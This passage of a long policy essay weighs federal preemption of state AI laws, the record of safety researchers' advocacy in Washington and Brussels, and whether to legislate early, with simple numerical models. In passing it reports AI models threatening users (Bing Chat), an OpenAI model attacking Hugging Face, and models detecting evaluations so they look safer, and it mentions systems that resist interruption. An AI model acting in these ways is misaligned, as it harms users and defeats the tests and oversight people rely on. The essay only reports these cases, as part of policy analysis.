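| Moratorium (2025) | No enforcement of most AI laws for ten years | The Senate removed it |
| Executive order (December 2025) | Lawsuits and pressure on funding | In force |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Three-year override of laws on model development | Discussion draft; a narrower bill followed |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Override of state duties on catastrophic risk | Not passed; Trahan summarised an updated version on 19 November |
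| Senate talks (September 2026) | Override of state AI laws, with a federal duty of care | Not passed |
| SAFE AI Act (November 2026) | States may add stronger rules | Outline only |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Anthropic's competing draft would also override state rules.

### A floor and a ceiling

A federal floor sets minimum duties and lets states add to them. A federal ceiling also sets the maximum. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy outlined a bill that Jacobs calls "a floor – not a ceiling" in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

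Suppose Congress passes a frontier law that proves too weak, and that each legislature has a 10 per cent chance of strengthening the rules in any given year. If the law bars stricter state rules, only Congress can act, and the chance of a correction within three years is 1 − 0.9^3, or 27 per cent. If it allows them, five large states could act as well, and the chance that at least one of the six legislatures does so is 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 per cent. The real advantage is smaller because legislatures hear from the same lobbyists and read the same news, so their decisions aren't independent. But one success may be enough, since no leading developer can easily avoid doing business in California.

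State legislatures can make up for a weak law in another state by passing stricter ones, but they can do little about a law that is too strict. If California's law is too strict, Texas can't fix it by passing a milder one, because a company operating in both states still has to obey California's. People who feared premature regulation in 2016 mostly worried about harsh or misguided rules. A federal override is a remedy for that problem because it can remove bad laws in every state at once, but it leaves the whole country dependent on the quality of a single federal law.

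The FRONTIER Act would give a new Commerce Department official the power to update parts of that law, which is more than California's officials have. But according to the bill's summary, the official may increase the compute and spending thresholds, with no mention of a power to lower them. Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's models, which came four months after the bill, suggests the thresholds may need to be lowered. Only Congress could then do so, and states might be unable to fill the gap, depending on how courts read "frontier AI". The bill does correct one early mistake in California's law by listing loss of control as a reportable incident even if no one is hurt.

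Safety researchers might also dislike how the bill would divide authority over AI. States could still regulate hiring, lending and other uses of AI, but not the catastrophic risks covered by the federal law. If Congress then neglected those risks, states could address only present harms. That would lock in a framing more firmly than anything in the record of Colorado or New York City, because a state legislature that wanted to change the framing would lack the power.

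State attorneys general could still enforce the FRONTIER Act if they opted in. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defended the same arrangement in the June draft as a single standard with several enforcers. State enforcement would help if the federal government stopped enforcing the law, but it would not protect against mistakes in the law itself.

### The case for one national rule

A developer may have 72 hours to report an incident in New York but 15 days in California, and its lawyers have to decide whether the incident meets each state's definition. Every new law adds another interpretation of terms like "material modification", and none of this extra legal work makes anyone safer.

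Separate state laws also multiply fixed costs, which are hardest on small firms. A small firm that sells hiring software in ten states might need ten legal reviews at $30,000 each, or $300,000 in all. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says the bill lets smaller innovators build things instead of navigating red tape (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*).

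But the firm in this example would gain nothing from the FRONTIER Act's override, because the override would not affect laws on hiring software. The state laws it would displace put their main duties on developers with revenues above $500 million, and they are unusually alike. Bullock calls the transparency provisions of the three statutes substantially identical and says the June draft copied some of California's almost word for word. The argument about small firms is therefore a good reason to harmonise laws on the use of AI, but a weak reason to override laws on frontier models.

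The federal government's greater capacity is a better reason to want federal law. Bullock argues that no state can match its experience in writing technical rules or act on threats to national security, and that building such expertise takes years. Delaying legislation has also not prevented federal intervention. On 12 June 2026 the administration used export controls, rather than a statute designed for AI, to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public.

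Bullock would let Congress override state laws on catastrophic risk and nothing else, provided that strong federal duties replace them. He opposed the June draft because it would also override other state laws, and he feared "locking in a good-but-ultimately-inadequate 2026 governance framework indefinitely". The draft's override and its main duties on developers were to last only three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Three years is a short time for a statute, but in frontier AI it is roughly the period between the release of ChatGPT and the signing of the RAISE Act.

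## Whether safety researchers' absence let others set the terms

By 2026 safety advocates were helping to write bills in Congress and several states. Others had written the first AI laws, while many safety researchers thought the risks were too poorly understood for binding rules. Critics of that caution say it let fairness researchers, civil-rights groups, industry and standards bodies decide what AI law was about. Their criticism holds only if safety researchers were absent and could have changed something by taking part.

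### Who took part

The White House inquiry of 2016 drew 161 responses, according to the announcement of their publication (Felten and Lyons, 2016). MIRI reprinted extracts from some that dealt with safety or the long term. Two were from its own staff, one from the Future of Humanity Institute, one from the Future of Life Institute, one from Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and one from a researcher at OpenAI. These six make up just under 4 per cent of the total, though MIRI may have left out other responses on these subjects.

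They had less competition than the total suggests. Most of the early responses in the published collection, White House OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), are short notes from private citizens, one of whom wrote only "Use Clarke's three laws!"

Safety researchers did take part, but their groups mainly asked for research, which let an advocate of light regulation cite them. The Future of Life Institute had written that the best way to keep AI beneficial was to support safety research, not to impede the technology. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, quoted that line in a submission that told officials not to discuss AI in alarming terms.

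In 2018 the European Commission picked 52 experts from 500 applicants to advise it on AI, VentureBeat reported. Many came from companies such as Google, Bosch and Bayer. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), was a member, and two CSER researchers advised the group, according to CSER's *EU Ethics Guidelines published* (2019). Organisations with other priorities also took part, including AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decisions. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2021) later described itself as a key partner of the EU on AI for years.

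The group's guidelines of April 2019 listed seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency, non-discrimination, and technical robustness and safety. Several resemble the duties the Commission proposed for high-risk systems two years later. A safety researcher could support most of the list, but it is about how to run an AI system well and gives little help in deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

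The Commission's 2021 draft attracted 304 responses, far more than other technology bills, according to Tech Monitor. The Future of Life Institute published its position two days before the deadline. Six researchers from Cambridge and Valencia, some of them at CSER, also replied. Both groups had commented on the Commission's earlier policy paper.

There is less evidence from the United States. It is unclear whether any safety organisation testified on New York City's hiring bill. Denver7 reported that more than 100 businesses, developers and entrepreneurs objected to Colorado's bill before its first hearing in April 2024, and that its supporters included lawyers from outside the state. Drea Modugno (2024) testified against the bill for the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce. None of these accounts mentions a safety organisation, but they do not list every witness.

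Meanwhile, funders worried about AI catastrophe were spending heavily in Washington. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Georgetown University called the largest American centre on AI and policy. Two more grants in 2021 brought the total to about $102 million. CSET first focused on AI and national security, and its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation.

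Open Philanthropy expected demands for government action to become more frequent, and wanted officials to have good advice when those demands came. It thought national-security officials often cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents. But Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) also lists, as a risk of the grant, that CSET might draw attention to AI and so cause premature regulation. Open Philanthropy trusted CSET to communicate carefully.

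Safety researchers took part in the EU's work from early on, and their funders were building influence in Washington. But before 2023 the researchers mostly didn't ask American lawmakers for binding rules, and they seem to have left the hiring and discrimination bills to others.

### What safety advocates asked for in Brussels

The EU's AI Act is the best test of the charge, because safety advocates put specific requests in writing before most politicians were interested. Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, urged the Commission to settle how the law should treat general-purpose systems in high-risk uses before those systems took over more of the market. Their example was a company that adapts a general language model for legal or medical decisions. The draft law did not make clear whether that company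 or the model's developer had to meet the requirements.

They also worried about rules going out of date. They wanted a fixed timetable for revisions, because arms control regimes had struggled to update their lists promptly. They also wanted the Commission to be able to add high-risk uses in new areas, but the final Act still limits it to the areas already listed. They suggested that a public database might record how much computation a system's developer had used. Legislators later went much further and used computation to decide which models face the strictest duties.

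Clarke and colleagues also saw a danger in technical standards. A company whose AI health adviser was less accurate for one group of patients might lobby for a measure of fairness that hid the problem. They recommended letting civil society groups attend standards meetings and submit their own proposals.

The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022) went further and proposed legal text for new articles that would apply to every general-purpose system.

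| What the institute wanted developers to do | What the final Act requires |
|---|---|
| Meet the high-risk rules on accuracy, robustness and security | Testing and security duties, only for models with systemic risk |
| Meet the other high-risk rules as far as possible | No such duty |
| Assess foreseeable misuse and look regularly for new risks | Assess and reduce systemic risks, only for models with systemic risk |
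| Give safety information to users and other companies | Give information to companies that build on the model |
| Register in an EU database | No such duty |
| Pass an assessment involving an outside body before sale | No such duty |

The institute won acceptance of its principle that a model's developer has duties of its own, but most developers got lighter duties than it had proposed. That may have been fortunate, because its definition covered translation and speech recognition systems that could serve several purposes, and many fairly harmless products would have needed an outside assessment. The proposal did not distinguish those products from the most capable models. The institute had noticed a real gap early, but its solution was rather blunt, roughly as people who feared premature regulation would have predicted, and two more years of negotiation produced a better-targeted rule.

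Its arguments were also mostly about present harms, and it never mentions extinction. The paper cites GPT-3's bias against Muslims and the personal data that some general-purpose systems had revealed. It also repeats an argument from ALLAI, a group that promotes responsible AI, that small European firms would otherwise have to make American models comply. People better known for work on present harms wanted much the same thing. Amba Kak, Timnit Gebru and others published a brief opposing an exemption for the developers of general-purpose AI, and 57 organisations and individuals signed it, according to the Mozilla Foundation. Fairness researchers were the safety researchers' allies on this question, so it makes little sense to say that they had taken the subject away from safety researchers.

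### ChatGPT as a rival explanation

Advocates may have had little to do with the result. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2023), the gap in the draft became clear after the release of ChatGPT, which luckily came while Parliament was still deliberating. On this view, legislators would have added duties for models even if no one had written to them in 2021.

Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, replies that several organisations had pointed out the gap in August 2021, and that ChatGPT made it "politically impossible to ignore". Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute and helped shape the provisions, so he is partly describing his own success. But the dates support his main point, because France proposed duties for general-purpose systems before ChatGPT came out.

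ChatGPT probably explains more of what happened afterwards. In 2023 Parliament finally backed duties for models regardless of their use, which the institute had wanted a year earlier. By then, advocates needed support just to keep what they had. President Macron of France was lobbying for exemptions that would help Mistral, and large technology companies were lobbying too (*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024)).

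It is harder to say who persuaded France in the first place. The institute was lobbying at the time, but so was ALLAI, and many governments had sent comments on the Slovenian exemption. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had also suggested covering general-purpose systems by default.

Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter at the Commission, blames some of the law's problems on the "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios" that followed ChatGPT. The article cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in AI development. If Mazzini is right, warnings of catastrophe did contribute to hasty drafting, as Karnofsky had feared. But legislators were in a hurry partly because the Commission's draft had left out general-purpose AI. They would have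 had less to do in 2023 if the Commission had acted on the quieter warnings of 2021.

### Whether advocates could have changed the state laws

Safety advocates would have found it much harder to influence the laws on hiring and discrimination. Even the technology association Chamber of Progress (2024), which opposed the Colorado bill, told the committee that the sponsor was "justly concerned with civil rights abuses". The two sides were arguing about how to prevent discrimination and what it would cost, so someone who wanted rules about pathogens would have been proposing a different bill.

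Rules on advanced models might have defeated Colorado's bill. The committee approved it by three votes to two, according to News From The States' *Colorado lawmakers consider landmark artificial intelligence regulations*, so losing one supporter would have stopped it there. Connecticut's Senate approved a similar bill the same day, and the hope was that states would pass a uniform law. An advocate who helped draft the common text early enough could, in principle, have put a clause about advanced models before several legislatures at once. But Virginia and Texas later decided against laws of this kind, so the clause would probably have failed there too.

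Safety advocates were supporting SB 1047 in California's legislature in spring 2024, so their silence in Colorado that year doesn't show that they were still holding back. They had chosen California, which had a willing sponsor and most of the companies they wanted to regulate.

When Colorado replaced its AI law in 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce both supported the new bill at its first hearing, according to Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* (2026). Those are the groups one would expect to bargain over a law on automated decisions. Their agreement did not cover catastrophic risk, but there is no sign that anyone had tried to include it.

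New York City's council began considering its hiring bill in February 2020, before OpenAI released GPT-3. A safety researcher testifying on the bill could have said something useful about testing software in general, but very little about how to compare selection rates between men and women.

### Regrets about silence and haste

People who held back can reply that they had few concrete proposals, and the 2016 submissions support this. The Future of Humanity Institute offered the White House four research topics, such as how to stop a learning system from resisting interruption, which nobody could have turned into a statute. The reply is weaker for 2021, when Clarke and colleagues made about a dozen specific recommendations. People could support some of the best, such as a database of AI safety incidents, without believing in a catastrophe.

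They can also argue that advocacy uses up credibility that was better saved. MIRI no longer thinks so. In its 2024 strategy, which Clark quotes in *Import AI 377*, it said that governments would pass strong enough laws only if policymakers understood that misaligned, smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone. If so, advocates gain little from protecting their credibility by leaving out the main argument.

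In 2019 Clark worked at OpenAI, where he helped warn that people might use the language model GPT-2 for misleading news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI at first released only part of the model for that reason, which many researchers took for marketing or ignorance. Five years later, Clark found that all the predicted misuses had happened, but mostly with much better models that came out much later, and that they had mattered less than he expected. The most disruptive use so far had been producing low-grade text to make money online, which OpenAI had not predicted.

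He suspects the caution also backfired. Other groups built and released similar models, partly to prove OpenAI wrong, and he thinks there would have been fewer copies if the company had published its own. Restricting the technology would not have worked for long anyway. By his rough and deliberately generous figures, training GPT-2 cost $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the 2024 cost at about $20.

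Clark concluded that people can be right about a danger but badly wrong about its timing and severity, which is a serious problem if they use the danger to justify laws now. He opposed licences for AI developers, among other proposals. He helps run a company that such rules would bind, though he also admitted that significant regulation might prove necessary if the technology kept improving as he expected. GPT-2 was a case of a company withholding a product, so it is weaker evidence about whether a quiet submission to a government consultation would have damaged anyone's reputation.

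*Import AI 410* (Clark, 2025) describes the conversation from the official's side. A senior official already dealing with a war, inflation and terrorist plots meets an earnest young researcher who says that everyone will die unless AI becomes the priority. The official consults other experts, who contradict the researcher and one another. Setting up an institute takes scarce staff from other work, and passing a law uses up political favours. Clark thinks that people who hold such views often don't realise "how completely crazy they sound". This is a good reason not to demand drastic laws from officials who have never heard the argument. It is also a reason to start explaining early, because an official who had been hearing about AI risk for years might find the argument less crazy.

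henryaj argues in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that people who worried early about AI often ended up helping to build it. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, for example, helped invent a way of training models on human feedback. The method was meant to make models safer, and it became essential to commercial chatbots. On this account, what safety researchers did inside AI companies mattered more than whether they spoke to legislators.

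### The backlash of 2023

When safety advocates did begin to press for rules in Washington, the reaction was quick. Brendan Bordelon's Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported on 13 October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had helped to start with nearly $3 million. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Within days, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence".

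Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on extinction would draw lawmakers away from bias and privacy, and that licences would entrench companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Ethics specialists objected to the fellowship arrangement. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest. Open Philanthropy's links to AI companies added to the concern. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, Muehlhauser sat on the company's board, and Karnofsky was married to its president.

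Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their views on AI risk. Open Philanthropy said it had no active role in choosing or placing fellows. But it had said in a document updated in August 2022 that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while also valuing a range of views. Moskovitz said he would give any profit from Anthropic to charity. Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June, which doesn't fit the theory that Anthropic and its allies were all working for the same rule.

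Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, also feared lock-in, but by safety advocates. He told Politico that Congress might give technology "one shot" before it stopped paying attention, and he didn't want safety advocates to use it up. Three years later, neither side has prevailed in Congress, which has not enacted licensing or a general law against discrimination by AI.

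The backlash supports the view that advocacy damages credibility, but much of the damage came from doing it quietly. A RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, had sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff and then asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the draft wasn't final. Funding experts instead of campaigning had seemed the cautious choice in 2019, but by 2023 it looked to outsiders like a hidden network, and Politico's article counted the CSET grants as part of it. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later made a similar case against Horizon. An organisation that had openly argued for its rules since 2016 would also have been criticised, but probably not for secrecy.

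Zwetsloot's best defence was that Congress had too few experts of its own and needed more to keep corporate lobbyists from overpowering it. Congress needed them whatever the fellows believed, and someone else could have met that need if the fellows hadn't.

### What would settle the question

No one can know what would have happened if safety researchers had been bolder from 2016 to 2022. An early campaign in Washington might have produced a sensible reporting law before ChatGPT, a licensing agency that covered the wrong systems, or only an earlier backlash. It might also have stopped funders from creating CSET, since a university may be less willing to host a think tank that looks like part of a campaign.

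The closest thing to a natural experiment is the EU Council's change of position between November 2021 and May 2022. The draft and most of the governments were the same, and ChatGPT didn't exist yet. The governments' written comments from those months could show whether they had borrowed arguments or wording from safety advocates. Even then, the comparison would be imperfect, because France had taken over the presidency from Slovenia and might have had its own reasons to change the text.

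California offers some evidence of how much a late start matters, since only about twenty months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53. Legislators and voters took far more interest in AI after ChatGPT, so this pace does not show that advocates who began in 2020 could have had a law by 2022. But even if an earlier start had brought the law forward by only a year, the state's incident-reporting duties would have covered all of 2025, when officials knew much less about what companies' models could do.

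## Waiting, or passing rules that are easy to revise

An earlier law might have given California an extra year of incident reports, but legislators would have written it knowing less. Even Dean Ball, a prominent advocate of waiting, supports some rules now. The remaining disagreement is about how much to enact before the risks are clear, and whether governments would correct an early mistake.

### Ball's case for small steps

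Ball favours waiting even though he puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent. He fears that a large early law would settle questions nobody can answer yet. "Regulation invites path dependency," he said in September 2025 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity.

AI companies, for example, could end up selling a cheap commodity, as utilities do, or dominating their market, as Standard Oil did. If a company grew powerful enough to rival governments, openly published models could be an important counterweight, but a law that made them too risky to publish would already have removed it. Ball also acknowledges that open models might turn out to be terrible.

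He also gives a technical example. The models of 2025 were poor at learning new skills on the job. If companies fix this by letting a model process far more text at once, the rules would hardly need to change. If a model instead keeps adjusting its own parameters after release, the results of safety tests done before release might no longer apply to it.

Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, sums up the danger as targeting the wrong problem, using the wrong tools and creating the wrong institutions, such as an agency that serves AI companies. Ball's example of a wrong tool is the compute threshold, which he expected to age "really poorly". Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models below California's threshold suggests he was right.

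Ball makes exceptions for well-defined problems. Mathematicians have very good reason to think that large quantum computers could break today's encryption, so a government can adopt replacements before anyone builds such a computer. On AI, he said, "You can do small things now, but you can't take big ambitious steps yet," and he counted SB 53 as a small thing. He also thought California had lost little when the governor vetoed SB 1047, because no catastrophe that the bill would have prevented had followed. That is weak evidence, since a precaution against rare disasters can be worthwhile even if none occurs for a year.

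His own forecasting record complicates the argument. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a podcast from June 2026, he said that little about AI's technical progress had surprised him, and that models with alarming hacking abilities had arrived roughly on schedule. If so, people knew more about the coming risks in 2024 than "we just don't know" suggests. They knew less about the economics and politics, which may stay unclear until the technology is everywhere. (Ball was about to start a policy team at OpenAI, but he had been making the case for waiting for more than two years.)

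Some of the best evidence for Ball's side comes from Amodei, who now wants binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that when Anthropic gave itself fixed lists of safety requirements for future models, requirements that hardly mattered could take up 95 per cent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. The 95 per cent is probably a figure of speech, but Amodei says Anthropic saw the pattern several times. The company could rewrite its own policy, which is much harder to do with a statute.

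In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, an engineer who writes as prof serious (2026) would use the waiting time to build the technical capacity to spot harm early and intervene quickly. To react fast, a government must already have staff, access to company data and legal powers, and it may need legislation to get them.

### What waiting can cost

In October 2024, a month after the SB 1047 veto, Anthropic urged governments in *The case for targeted regulation* to act within eighteen months. It warned that delay might lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that slowed progress without preventing the risks. Anthropic also shared part of the older fear. It thought one of the worst things that could happen to efforts to prevent catastrophes was for people to associate the necessary rules with burdensome or illogical ones.

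The eighteen months ended in April 2026 without a federal law on frontier models. Two months later, officials issued the export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5. Ball complained that they had imposed controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice. According to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two critics of AI regulation, called such interventions arbitrary and unexplained, and expected them to make companies slower to release new models.

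This fits Anthropic's warning only in part, because the government was using an old power and wasn't responding to an accident. But it is evidence against the assumption that a government without an AI law will leave AI alone until it understands more.

An OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face in July was the kind of accident that could test the warning about hasty legislation, and no hasty statute followed. In late September, Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, described governments as mostly "debating, drafting and waiting". But nobody died in the attack, so it is a poor guide to what legislators would do after an accident that killed people. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI wanted mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate and a plan for the government's response in place before the next major incident.

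Rules might also come too late to help. Davidson (2023), in *The Danger of Runaway AI*, argued that the danger could emerge suddenly if AI sped up AI research, and that governments should therefore license frontier developers in advance. Ball would regard a licensing system as the kind of ambitious step to avoid. Fast progress supports both positions, because it leaves less time to prepare and also makes detailed laws go out of date sooner.

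Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) use Ball's concept of path dependence to argue against delay in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom commissioned after his veto. They argue that early choices in a technology's design also create path dependence, and their main example is the internet. Its builders designed it for a small community of users who trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them. Morris was convicted under a 1986 computer-crime law, but the weaknesses remained. By 2002 so many companies and users depended on the network that it was too late to secure its foundations.

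The example shows that a technology can become as hard to change as a law, which was Collingridge's point. It can't show that a security law in the 1970s would have worked. Officials would have written it for a network of researchers, with no idea of online shopping. Bommasani and colleagues also looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, and their other main cases are tobacco and fossil fuels, where delay did great harm. They give brief examples of rules that worked, such as seat belts and building codes. Readers can't learn from this selection how often early rules backfire.

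### Evidence that only a rule would produce

In 2024, seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that policymakers should hold the risks behind "highly committal" policy to a high standard of evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that such standards can keep the evidence from ever appearing.

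Companies often keep what they know to themselves. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the cause, so other researchers couldn't learn from it. Companies also have a reason not to create evidence. Casper and his co-authors quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw could later help the other side in a lawsuit. A company that follows this advice will have few documents about danger even if its product is dangerous, so requiring such documents before regulating will cause long delays.

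They distinguish substantive rules, which govern what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports would reduce the ignorance. They listed fifteen such measures in February 2025 and judged that the EU had fully adopted nine, and Britain and the United States one each. California has since adopted several.

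They call the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible", since at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork. They seem right about the downside but too hopeful about the benefit. New York City's bias audit requirement is a process rule, and under it outsiders can't tell which employers are breaking the law. California's incident reporting apparently missed the most important incident of 2026 because of a definition. A badly written process rule may do little damage, but it can also produce little evidence while giving legislators the impression that somebody is keeping watch.

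Casper and his co-authors also object that the article did not list the links that five of the seventeen researchers had to companies that AI rules might affect. By 2025, however, the two camps wanted much the same things. The California report, which Bommasani co-wrote, also recommended rules that generate evidence, including incident reporting. That year the original seventeen and three others who had worked on the California report published an article in *Science* on how evidence and policy should inform each other. They pointed to a 2019 law that makes federal agencies plan what evidence they will gather, and wanted the government to apply it to AI.

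So Ball, Casper and Bommasani could all support a law like SB 53. They would disagree much more about letting a government license or block models.

### A model with invented numbers

Suppose a legislature could pass such a stronger rule now. With probability 0.4 the rule is right, and is worth 10. Otherwise it is wrong and costs 1 a year until legislators amend it. If the chance of amendment in any year is r, a wrong rule lasts 1/r years on average, so the expected value of acting now is

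0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × (1/r) = 4 − 0.6/r

At r = 0.1, a wrong rule lasts ten years on average and acting now is worth −2. At r = 0.5, it lasts two years and acting now is worth 2.8. Acting now is worth zero at r = 0.15. If waiting is worth 2 because legislators will know more later, acting now is better only when r is above 0.3.

The rule has the same 40 per cent chance of being right throughout. Two people could agree about the science and still disagree about whether to legislate, because one expects bad laws to last two years and the other expects ten. Colorado replaced its 2024 law after two years, which would fit an r of about 0.5. The EU took 25 years to change its GMO rules for gene-edited crops, which would fit an r of about 0.04 and make acting now worth −11. One case can't establish a rate, but these two are far enough apart to support either legislating now or waiting.

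Waiting looks worse if an accident could happen in the meantime. Suppose the wait lasts three years, after which a well-informed law worth 2 would pass, but an accident before then would lead to a hasty law worth −3. If the chance of an accident is 10 per cent each year, the chance of three years without one is 0.9^3, or 73 per cent. The expected value of waiting is then 0.73 × 2 − 0.27 × 3, or about 0.6.

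| Yearly chance of an accident | Value of waiting | Acting now is better if r is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 20% | −0.4 | 0.14 |

The table slightly overstates the case for early action, because a wrong early rule might not prevent the accident or the hasty law that followed. If such a rule left the country just as exposed for those three years, the middle figure in the last column would rise from 0.18 to about 0.21.

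A bigger omission is that opponents of a good rule can usually weaken it through the same procedure that makes bad rules easier to fix. Suppose the right rule's value of 10 comes as 1 a year for ten years, and its opponents have a 10 per cent chance each year of getting rid of it. On average it then delivers about 6.5 instead of 10. With r at 0.5, acting now is worth 0.4 × 6.5 − 1.2, or 1.4, which is less than the 2 from waiting. A modest risk of weakening is therefore enough to reverse the case for acting early with rules that are easy to revise.

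### Making a law easier to revise

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Ball included one in a draft federal bill, which he published as *Be It Enacted* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The bill would bar states from passing certain kinds of AI laws, such as those on algorithmic pricing or algorithmic discrimination, for three years. The bar would then lapse automatically, but large developers would permanently have to disclose their safety practices. The 2025 moratorium, which Sanders and Schneier (2025) opposed in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, would have lasted ten years.

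An expiry date limits the damage from a wrong rule, but it also lets opponents end a good rule by blocking its renewal. In the model, a three-year sunset limits the harm from a wrong rule to 3. If legislators always renew a right rule, and nobody amends either kind of rule sooner, acting now is worth 4 − 1.8, or 2.2, slightly more than waiting. If they never renew it, the right rule delivers only 3 and acting now is worth −0.6. Acting now beats waiting only if the chance of renewal is above about 93 per cent, which is probably too much to expect of Congress. Ball's version partly avoids this problem because the provision that expires is the one restraining the states, but companies that liked the restraint would still have three years to lobby for an extension.

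Required reviews, which SB 53 and the AI Act both include, are less drastic. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as its number, which would matter if compute stopped being a useful guide to danger. A review ensures that somebody looks at the rule, but it raises r only if somebody then acts, which California's legislature doesn't have to do. Lobbyists can also plan around a fixed review date.

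Legislators can instead let officials change parts of a law themselves, as the European Commission can with the AI Act's compute threshold. But later officials may want the opposite of what the legislature intended. Biden's 2023 order on AI was an extreme case because he issued it without Congress, so Trump could revoke it without Congress too. Casper and his co-authors noted that the revocation might also permanently stall a reporting rule that the Commerce Department had proposed under the order.

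A legislature could limit this risk by letting officials tighten a rule quickly but deciding itself whether to loosen it. The FRONTIER Act's power to raise its thresholds is closer to the reverse. Neither arrangement is neutral, because people would want loosening to be easy if they mainly fear burdensome early rules, and hard if they mainly fear a catastrophe.

Duties can also depend on what tests show a model can do. Anthropic has used this approach in its own safety policy since 2023, and in 2024 it offered the policy as a prototype for regulation. If a model can give serious help with a biological weapon, for example, the company must add stronger safeguards. A law like this would impose little burden if the feared capability never appeared. It would also need fewer amendments than a list of fixed requirements, because the duties would adjust to the danger as models changed.

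In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress to require tests that would put the idea into law. Amodei listed four dangers for the tests to cover: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A compute threshold would still decide which models needed testing, so the requirement would have the same blind spot as existing laws.

Tests are also easy to get wrong. The California report cites evidence that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, which could make them look safer than they are. Whoever controls the test can also weaken the law without changing its text. The US government assesses models' hacking abilities in a classified process under a 2026 executive order, according to FAS's *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment*. Ball objects to testing models that the public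 doesn't know exist against standards that officials can't disclose. If those officials relaxed the standards, outsiders wouldn't know to object.

Transparency-first laws, such as SB 53, require companies to disclose information before the state tells them what to do. Amodei says Anthropic supported such laws because the form of the risks was still unclear in 2023 and 2024, and because legislators could use what they learned from the disclosures to write better-targeted rules later. In the model, disclosure mainly raises the value of waiting, since legislators learn more in the meantime. A mistake does little harm, because the state hasn't told anyone how to build an AI model. The duties are also easy to weaken, since companies can promise less.

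This approach depends on legislators passing a second law, which they are not obliged to do. American cigarette packs, for example, carried a one-line warning from 1966. Bommasani and colleagues describe how tobacco companies had lobbied for that line in place of a stronger warning, and how weak federal rules then overrode state efforts to do more. The companies' own research became public mainly through lawsuits, which they settled with the states in 1998.

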